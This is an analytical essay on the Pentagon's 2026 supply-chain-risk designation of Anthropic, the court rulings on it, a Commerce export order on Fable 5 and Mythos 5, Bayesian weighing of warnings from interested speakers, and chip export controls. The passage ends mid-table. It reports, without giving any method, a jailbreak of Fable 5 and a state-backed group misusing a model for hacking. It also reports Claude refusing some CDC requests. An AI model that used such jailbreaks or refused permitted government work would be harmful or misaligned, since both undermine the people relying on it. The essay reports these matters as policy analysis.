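In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, and he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling firms to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

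Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo justifying the label. He argued that an AI model is a black box, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its lines. He also said the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. By his account, its leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, in a conversation with a software supplier.

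The government's lawyers denied that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. They said Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. They also said the Pentagon could not remove Claude from its systems just by ending its own contracts, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell. At a hearing in May, the Pentagon said the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its service over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

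Anthropic's answer was largely technical. It said that once the department has installed a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. Any new version must pass tests by the department and the cloud companies that host it. The limits on military use exist only in the contract. The government often cited an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that he had no objection to the operation in question, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic said the label was retaliation.

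Judge Rita Lin agreed. She had blocked the measures provisionally in March, and on 27 August she struck most of them down in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her evidence of pretext was of the kind that had caught out Ross:

- Hegseth ordered the label on a Friday, and Michael produced the analysis on the Monday. No earlier record mentioned a supply chain risk from Anthropic, although the department had spent 18 months vetting the company before giving it a Top Secret clearance.
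- The reason changed during the lawsuit. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions, and the government eventually conceded that remote access was not its "true concern".
- The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
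- The law requires officials to consider milder measures. Hegseth said that none were available, but the department's files contain no discussion of any.
- The department's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. Michael, who was bargaining with the company, wrote it instead.

Some of Lin's evidence is weaker than the rest. A product can be essential and its maker unreliable, which is a common reason to worry about a supply chain. The threat to use the Defense Production Act therefore did not necessarily contradict the label, though Lin thought it did. The government's shifting account of the danger is harder to explain. If the danger lay in the contract terms, a better contract would have removed it. But the government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and on that theory Michael had no reason to pursue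 a deal.

### Two statutes and two answers

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and the second law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That court reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
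|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" it | the same, or extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and result | District court in California: unlawful | D.C. Circuit: lawful |
| Position in late November 2026 | struck down | in force, with a request for rehearing undecided |

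Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, saw little need for a theory of sabotage. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users from doing things they wanted to do. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. On this view, it does not matter that Anthropic cannot reach an installed model, because a refusal during an operation does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favours regulation.

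The decision rests on a broad reading of "manipulate", which the majority took to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. A company could therefore be a supply chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department dislikes would certainly count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with her, though it filed a brief supporting Anthropic and its members sell to the government. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for preferring a dictionary to Congress's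 own account of the threats it had in mind.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were deciding different questions. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might subvert a system, and nobody had produced evidence that it was. The appeals court had to decide whether "any person" might limit how a product works, and Anthropic openly does. The courts do disagree about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals court found an ordinary refusal to buy on the seller's terms.

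The WTO panel's four steps distinguish the measures more sharply than either court did, though they have no legal force here. The first step is easily met because the United States was in an active military conflict. In his memo, Michael named a specific interest, keeping software from failing in battle. Removing Claude from weapons and intelligence systems plausibly protects that interest. Forbidding every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic does not, because a caterer on an army base can use Claude for its accounts without touching a weapon. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose that ban. Trump's order that civilian agencies such as the housing finance regulator stop using Claude is nearly as hard to connect with the battlefield.

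Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling too. The label has outlasted both Lin's ruling and the President's change of mind. Trump said in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but in early September Michael announced that it was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

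### The directive of 12 June

The second dispute ended before any known court ruling. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government preview their most capable models before anyone else. Participation was voluntary, and the threshold for covered models was classified. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees in the United States. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic cut off every customer because complying user by user would have been difficult.

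Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also used a rule that requires licences when a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. According to the security news site HEAL Security, Commerce had never used the Act's power over emerging technologies against an AI model already on the market.

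The government had specific grounds for concern. Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, and models of this class have unusual hacking abilities. Foreign intelligence services also use such tools. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites Anthropic's own report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. If the jailbreak worked, any delay gave such groups an opportunity to use it, and an official who waited for a full investigation would have had to answer for the result.

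Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration of the jailbreak and found only minor weaknesses, of a kind also found in other widely available models. If that is right, the order singled out one company for a general problem. RUSI suggests that Washington was making a public example of Anthropic to show how much control it could exert over any AI developer. The order did come ten days after the government had asked for early access as a favour, and three months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

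The directive does fairly well on the WTO panel's steps. A government that wants to keep a product from foreign military intelligence can rely on the part of Article XXI about supplies for a military, which does not require an emergency. The stated interest was specific enough, and blocking foreign access plausibly serves it. The scope is less convincing, because a jailbreak works for anyone who types it. The order would not have stopped an American criminal or a spy with an American's account, and it locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped with a repair. The government could reply that it used the power it had, since export law lets Commerce control only foreign access.

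It is also odd that the order covered Mythos 5 if the jailbreak was the only reason for it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version with safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted groups and already lacked some of those safeguards. A jailbreak that strips Fable's safeguards therefore matters a great deal, but it changes little for Mythos. A fear that Mythos might leak abroad would explain the order better. The National Security Agency was using Mythos and also lost access, which suggests that nobody had planned the order's effects very carefully.

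Testing for pretext requires internal records like the ones that exposed Ross, and the public has almost none in this case. Useful records would show whether officials had tested the jailbreak before the order, whether they had checked rival models for the same weakness, and what they asked Anthropic for in return for lifting the order. Pretext would also have been hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which the Supreme Court decided the census case. Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims.

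Commerce let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the directive altogether on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal is consistent with both a sincere precaution that ended once officials had looked into the problem and an attempt to gain leverage that ended once the company had begun to cooperate.

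### Where judicial tests break down

Secret evidence can make a security justification hard to test. Article XXI lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure would harm its security, so a panel may have to judge plausibility from very little evidence. In the TikTok case, the government gave the courts classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court decided on the public record alone, which was possible only because that record was strong enough. The executive order of June 2026 will be harder to review because its threshold is classified, and a company that believes officials have applied it unfairly cannot show where it lies. Secrecy played little part in the Pentagon case, since the government filed its whole record publicly.

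Deference makes a government's victory hard to interpret. The D.C. Circuit said it owed the department more deference on assessments of national security, so its ruling means the department's judgement fell within what the law allows, not that the judges thought Anthropic dangerous. A government's defeat is more informative, because it comes despite that deference. Judges also differ in how much they defer, and the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

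Delay often determines the practical outcome. More than four years passed between Trump's first steel tariffs and the panels' rulings, and the tariffs are still in force at higher rates. Anthropic got a provisional order from Lin within 17 days of suing, but by then contractors were already looking for replacements, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. Such harm falls hardest on small firms, which are more likely to give in than to sue.

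Mixed motives are the hardest problem, because most decisions have several. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it could have. The justices in the TikTok case asked a similar question about Congress and were satisfied. Judges have to infer the answer from the order of events and from what officials wrote, which favours officials who write little or choose their words carefully. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". If he had ordered the same measures in a dry letter about software reliability, Claude would have been just as dangerous or safe, but Lin would have had much less evidence of retaliation.

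## How much to believe a speaker with a stake

Judges can work out an official's real reason from memos and emails, but someone who hears a warning about AI usually knows only what the speaker said and roughly what they stand to gain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, turns those two things into a number for how much to believe the warning.

Suppose an official wants to know whether a new AI model could help amateurs break into hospital networks. Before anyone says anything, she puts the chance at p = 0.1. Then a speaker warns her that the model is dangerous. To use the warning she needs two more numbers:

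- a, the chance that this speaker would warn her if the danger were real;
- b, the chance that this speaker would warn her if it were not.

Her new probability is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The formula is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 hypothetical models like this one, 100 of them dangerous and 900 harmless. A university researcher with no stake warns about 80 of the dangerous models and, by honest mistake, 90 of the harmless ones, so 80 of the 170 warnings are right, or 47 per cent. A security firm that sells protection against hackers warns about 95 of the dangerous models and 630 of the harmless ones, so 95 of its 725 warnings are right, or 13 per cent. The models' own developer, which would lose sales by warning, warns about 40 of the dangerous models and 9 of the harmless ones, so 40 of its 49 warnings are right, or 82 per cent.

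| Speaker | a | b | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Security firm that profits from alarm | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Developer that loses by alarm | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often security firms or AI developers raise false alarms. Readers can substitute their own. The strength of a warning depends on the ratio of a to b, which is 8 for the researcher, about 1.4 for the security firm and 40 for the developer. The security firm misses almost no real dangers, but its warning is weak evidence because it would probably have warned even if there were no danger.

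The reverse is true of silence. If the security firm has examined the model and raises no concerns, the official can nearly stop worrying. The developer's silence should reassure her much less, because the developer would keep quiet about most real dangers.

The starting probability still matters a great deal. After the security firm's warning, someone who began at 50 per cent moves to 58, and someone who began at 1 per cent moves to 1.4. Two reasonable people who disagreed before the warning will therefore still disagree after it, and roughly the same thing happens whenever an AI executive talks about extinction.

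### When a and b are guesses

An official never knows a and b exactly, but for a single warning she can use her average guess for each, as long as her doubts about the speaker have nothing to do with whether the danger is real. For the security firm the guess hardly matters, because the warning raises the probability from 10 to 21 per cent if b is 0.4 and leaves it at 10 if b is 0.95.

The strength of the developer's warning as evidence depends much more on the exact numbers. If b is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the probability after the warning falls from 82 per cent to 47. A possible hidden motive weakens the warning even more. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the developer secretly profits from alarm, perhaps because it is about to sell a safer model, and so behaves like the security firm. The averages become a = 0.455 and b = 0.079, and the warning raises the probability only to 39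 per cent. The official should also now think it about 62 per cent likely that the developer has a hidden motive, because companies with one issue most of the warnings she will hear.

Checking whether a claim really goes against the speaker's interest is therefore worth the time. Some of the best examples of such claims come from older disputes. The Defense Secretary's memo on steel undercut a cabinet colleague's case, and a Huawei executive agreed to a damning report on the company's engineering. A hidden gain is hard to imagine in either case.

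A warning should make the listener less worried only in the unusual case where b, the chance of a warning if the model is harmless, is larger than a, the chance of one if it is dangerous. A company with a dangerous model might keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, while a company with a harmless model boasts about how frightening it is. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, a warning lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 7. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, studied a similar effect in elections, where attacks on a candidate sometimes strengthen supporters' good opinion. Psychologists often attribute this to motivated reasoning, but the paper describes conditions under which a perfectly rational voter would react the same way. A listener needs a specific reason to think b exceeds a, because general distrust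 of the speaker only justifies moving the two numbers closer together.

### Talk that nobody can check

Speakers know that listeners will discount what they say, and they adjust. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information gets through when both sides understand this. In its model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not. The expert faces no direct penalty for lying and nobody can check what he says, but the decision-maker knows how far his wishes differ from her own.

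Suppose a lab knows how dangerous a type of model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The lab wants them 10 points stricter, because strict rules hurt its rivals. If the official believed the lab's figures, the lab would add 10 to the true one. She would learn to subtract 10, and the lab would then add 20. This would keep repeating, so she can't rely on any precise figure the lab gives.

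Two vague messages can be credible, "under 30" and "over 30". The official sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. If the danger is 20, the lab wants rules at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "under 30". If the danger is 50, the lab wants 60, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully reports "over 30". The dividing line is 30 because at a danger of 30 the lab wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

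The lab can send three believable messages when the gap between the two sides' wishes shrinks to 5 points, but none once the gap reaches 25, and the official should then ignore what it says. Sobel and Crawford proved that, in general, messages reveal only a range and that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

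In this example, "under 30" is also a much narrower range than "over 30", so a lab that favours strict rules gives more precise information when it says a danger is low.

These assumptions are hard to meet. Officials rarely know how far a lab's wishes differ from their own, since the same lab can gain from alarming one audience and reassuring another. The model also assumes that the expert knows the truth, but AI developers are often guessing about what their next system will do.

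### Why an official might prefer a biased adviser

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one.

Suppose the official will restrict the model only if she thinks the probability of danger is above 50 per cent. The neutral researcher's warning would raise her estimate only to 47 per cent, so nothing the researcher says can change her decision, but the developer's warning would. Now suppose she is cautious and restricts anything above 5 per cent. She already plans to restrict the model, and the developer's silence would leave her at 6 per cent, so only the security firm's silence would change her mind. In each case the useful adviser is the one who shares her inclination, because advice that goes against that inclination is stronger evidence.

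Calvert's result means that consulting like-minded advisers can be a sensible use of limited time, even though it looks closed-minded. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the dangers of a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. The argument is easy to abuse, because it only works for leaders who change their plans when they get such advice. A president who surrounds himself with allies and then fires the one who objects doesn't benefit from their bias.

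Governments also have to choose between advisers who know a lot and advisers they trust. An AI lab knows its own models far better than a ministry's staff do, but its interests differ from the government's. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader in this position. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may at first stop consulting the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows larger still. The informed adviser has more reason not to exaggerate when his word alone settles the question, because the decision might then go further than even he wants.

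### Rivals and checkable facts

Listeners can learn more from speakers who can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates research on unverifiable talk from research on "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Under those conditions, a suspicious listener can do well by assuming the worst about anything missing. If a lab publishes good results for six safety tests out of seven, the reader assumes the seventh went badly. A lab that passed all seven therefore publishes all seven, and a lab that did fairly well on the last test also publishes that result to keep readers from assuming it was terrible.

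This reasoning fails when the reader does not know whether the lab ran the test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) quotes one developer as saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A gap in a report may therefore mean that the company does not know the answer, which is a different problem from hiding it.

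*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models when a decision-maker can count on competing parties to expose what their rivals hide, assuming the information is verifiable. In the model, a shrewd decision-maker who knows the subject and what each party wants may not need competition at all. One who lacks that knowledge generally cannot rely on competition alone, but it can make up for her ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

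The June 2026 dispute over the Fable jailbreak came close to meeting the conditions, because Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about facts an engineer could check. Open-weight developers and closed labs are also natural opponents over whether companies should publish their models, so each has a reason to produce the evidence the other leaves out.

But closed labs and open-weight developers also share many interests, such as cheap electricity, more data centres and limited legal liability. On those questions no company has a reason to publish facts that weaken their shared position, so a hearing with ten firms might be no more informative than a hearing with one.

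### Ten companies with the same interest

If ten security firms warned the official and their warnings were independent, she could multiply together the ten ratios of 1.36. That gives about 21, enough to raise her estimate from 10 per cent to 70.

Warnings are not independent if they all have the same cause. Suppose that if the danger were not real, there would still be a 70 per cent chance that raising the alarm was good for business, and that all ten firms would raise it whenever it was. Hearing from the tenth firm then adds nothing to hearing from the first, and the official should still put the chance that the danger is real at 13 per cent. The same applies to warnings from a company, its investors, its trade association and the think tank it funds.

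Separate evidence would make the firms separate witnesses. If three of them had each run their own tests, using different methods, and published the results, the official could count those three. A firm with the same stake as the others that says the danger is small also deserves attention, because by the table's figures silence or dissent from such a firm outweighs several warnings.

Scientific papers can multiply a claim in the same way. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Industry-funded papers were far more likely to be heavily cited, and they cited each other more than they cited other work. A reader who finds a claim in five papers might be looking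 at one lab's result five times. The measured effect was small, however, at around two per cent, so it is a reason to trace citations but hardly proves an echo chamber.

### Paying to be believed

A speaker can also do something that a liar would not find worth copying. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973 using job applicants. An employer cannot see who is able, but able people can earn a degree with less effort. If a degree takes less able people more effort than the better job is worth to them, only able people will get one, and the employer can use it to identify them even if the courses taught them nothing useful.

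The political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two ways governments do this. A government can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be painful to break.

Suppose an insincere AI company would gain $300 million from looking cautious, while being believed is worth $800 million to a sincere one because it also wants the rules it is asking for. A gesture that costs $500 million would distinguish them because only the sincere company would make it, whereas both would make one that costs $100 million. For AI companies, the most likely candidates for such a costly gesture are pausing training and giving outsiders access to unreleased models.

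The relevant cost is the speaker's net cost, after subtracting any benefits. When DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, it had little to lose and expected to profit from the substitutes, so the promise was less of a sacrifice than it looked.

Lying in a filing to investors carries some risk, so statements there are better evidence than talk that carries none, though they aren't proof. The risk is lower for an exaggerated warning than for a false reassurance, since few shareholders will sue because a company listed one danger too many. A warning in Anthropic's filing therefore carries fairly little risk for the company, and a specific reassurance would be stronger evidence.

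Even a perfect signal proves only that the speaker is sincere. If the security firm could prove that it had no interest in false alarms, the official should believe it only as much as the neutral researcher, whose warning raised her estimate to 47 per cent, because honest people make mistakes too. The developer's warning deserves more belief only because people who stand to lose by speaking usually check very carefully first.

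### What sponsors do to findings

Researchers have measured the effect of a stake most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues that Cochrane published in 2017, examined whether studies of drugs and devices favour the companies that pay for them. It combined 75 papers comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies.

| Sponsored compared with other studies | Ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
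|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Reached favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Had favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Had conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Reported satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

The sponsored studies were no sloppier than the others by the usual standards, and they more often reported adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets the real treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias enters in ways the standard checks miss. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists possible sources, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Because the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often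 with their results, a simple precaution is to read a sponsored study's numbers before its summary.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive", but the review itself rates its quality as moderate on whether products worked, low on conclusions, and very low on harms.

The ratio of 1.27 can't be used directly as a discount, because it doesn't measure how much to trust a given study. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial comes out favourable for 80 per cent of working drugs and 20 per cent of useless ones. Half of independent trials are then favourable, and a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 per cent of sponsored ones are. If the extra successes all come from making useless drugs look good, the favourable rate for useless drugs rises from 20 to 47 per cent. A favourable sponsored trial then raises the chance that the drug works from 50 per cent to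 63, while an independent trial would raise it to 80. If companies instead pay to test drugs they have good reason to expect will work, the extra successes are genuine and need no discount. The truth is probably somewhere between, and Lundh and colleagues think bias explains a large part of the difference.

The effect may vary a lot between fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a 2007 analysis of nutrition studies, in which the ratio of favourable to unfavourable conclusions was seven times as high in studies funded entirely by industry as in studies with no industry funding.

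There seems to be no comparable ratio for AI research, but several studies address similar questions. The widest gap is in programming, where *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted coding, found that claims by vendors and users cluster about 70 percentage points above independent measurements. In a vendor's trial, 95 developers finished a small task 55 per cent faster with AI. In an independent trial published in July 2025, AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers by 19 per cent across 246 tasks.

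Those trials differed in much more than who paid. The vendor's took about two hours and used one artificial task, while the independent one followed people on real projects for months. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found a large average gain in laboratory experiments (0.73 standard deviations), a small one in companies (0.19) and practically none in open-source projects (0.01). The last two were not reliably different from zero. The paper tested six explanations for the variation but did not test funding, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from sponsorship and how much from setting. The tools were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

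The independent trial also shows that people with nothing to sell can be wrong in the vendors' favour. Its 16 developers thought afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

In medical AI, it is easy to read too much into differences between industry-funded studies and others. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compared studies of software that looks for broken bones on scans. In four industry-funded studies, the software caught 94 per cent of fractures and correctly cleared 86 per cent of patients without one. In 11 other studies, the figures were 89 and 90 per cent. A product that flags more scans will catch more fractures but clear fewer patients without one, and the ranges for the two groups of studies overlap. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, a review of a test for infections, notes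 that evidence on sponsorship bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy is still limited.

What companies leave out may matter more than what they distort. Reuel and colleagues scored AI developers' own reports on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for no information to 3 for a full account. The reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The team found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, so its search for privacy studies would have missed outsiders who ignored privacy. The method doesn't as easily explain the decline in reporting within companies. Meta published detailed bias tests for its early models but only vague remarks about bias for its most recent one. A developer told the team that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies "just don't report anything."

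Sponsors can also shape a field without changing any results. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers about social media in leading journals. Half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, and most of those papers did not disclose the ties. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Even if all of those papers are correct, a company that supports scientists whose questions it finds comfortable will still skew the literature toward those questions.

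### Sincere believers

The same kind of selection makes it harder to judge the testimony of people who work at AI labs. Many took their jobs because they already thought AI was dangerous and wanted to help make it safe. They are sincere, and it seems unfair to treat them like the security firm.

Suppose half of all engineers who study a danger come to believe in it if it is real, and a tenth do if it is not. A warning from an engineer picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the official's estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to 36. But if a lab hires only believers, everyone who works there will warn her whether or not the danger is real. Their warnings have a ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate, however many she hears and even if all of them are sincere.

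The official can get some of it back. She can ask what share of engineers in general agree, since the filter does not affect them. She can also ask employees what they have seen since they joined, and whether it made them more or less worried. Those who changed their minds in either direction are worth listening to. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is strong evidence that he meant his call for a pause. It would be stronger evidence of danger if something he saw at work had changed his mind.

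### Stock options

Many employees of AI companies hold shares or options, which gain value if the share price rises. A warning from one of them might cost that employee money by frightening investors or prompting regulation. It might instead make the employee richer by advertising how powerful the company's models are and burdening smaller rivals with expensive rules.

If the official cannot tell which kind of speaker she is hearing, and thought the two equally likely before the warning, she should average a and b across the two kinds. This gives 0.675 and 0.355, and the answer is 17 per cent. Averaging the two earlier answers, 82 and 13 per cent, would give about 47 per cent, which is too high because speakers who profit from warnings issue so many more of them that any given warning probably came from one.

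The content of an employee's warning can be a better guide to whether to believe it than the employee's financial stake. "Our next model will be frighteningly capable" might be good for the share price. "We shipped this model after the safety team asked for more time" is bad for the share price under almost any theory, and an outsider with access to the records could check the claim.

### Critics with funding of their own

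People who accuse AI companies of self-interest also need funding. A charity that campaigns on catastrophic risk raises less money if the risk looks small, so its warnings deserve about the same discount as a security firm's, and any report it publishes saying that a danger is overblown deserves close attention.

Other speakers gain from keeping people calm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article whose 17 authors urged governments to gather more evidence before passing binding AI rules. Five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. Disclosure would have given readers reason to put less weight on their reassurance. By the table's figures, a reader who starts at 50 per cent drops to 18 per cent if they take a calm speaker to be neutral, but only to 38 per cent if they know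 the speaker would lose from alarm.

The article's argument that laws need evidence requires no such discount, because anyone can inspect it.

In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares such calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. She cites a study of a handful of leading universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. She also quotes S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while the company was concealing what it knew, and who later called the demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Scientists commonly demand proof too, so the demand by itself is almost no evidence of guilt (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

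DuPont's early promise to stop making CFCs if the research justified it was weak because the company could still decide which research was credible. Critics, whether sceptical or alarmed, can do better by giving up that freedom and writing down in advance which test result would change their minds and which outside body should run the test.

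## Chip export controls: comparing the measure with the threat

Someone unsure how far to believe Nvidia or Anthropic about China can look at what the US government has done. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The government has tightened and loosened the rules many times since, so there is a long record of its conduct to compare with the declared threat, as Floyd's match test requires.

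### Who wants the chips kept out, and who wants them sold

The 2022 controls aimed to slow China's military modernisation. Supporters also cite hacking, which the most capable models do best, and the pace of AI development. A country with more computing power can train better models sooner and run more copies of them, so a shortage of chips would hold China back in every use of AI.

Chips are also easy to police. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the policy partly to Ben Buchanan, a scholar who later advised President Biden. He argued that of AI's three inputs (data, algorithms and computing power), computing power gave the United States its most lasting advantage, because few places make advanced chips and officials can stop a shipment.

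Anthropic told the Commerce Department in 2025 that American dominance in AI depended on keeping the country's advantage in computing power. Anthropic gains if fewer chips go to China, because it competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them and needs enormous amounts of computing power itself. Other supporters of export controls, such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, sell neither chips nor models. The foundation's witness warned Congress in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) that "myths" were leading policymakers towards a losing path.

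Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has led the case against the controls. The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* reported his claim that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. He also said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that America leads only if those developers build on American technology. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and their money will help Huawei catch up. Nvidia's lost sales are a commercial problem, and they become a security problem only if the money would have paid for research that keeps American chips ahead.

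Asked in July 2025 whether China's armed forces would use his chips, Huang said "We don't have to worry about that". He argued that Beijing knew Washington could cut off the supply at any time (Taipei Times (2025)). This is hard to reconcile with his argument about dependence, because the same fear should also deter prudent Chinese companies. Huang could answer that losing a supplier is a greater risk for an army, which might lose a war, than for a company, which would lose money.

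### The sequence and four questions

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce requires licences to sell China chips above set performance limits |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the limits |
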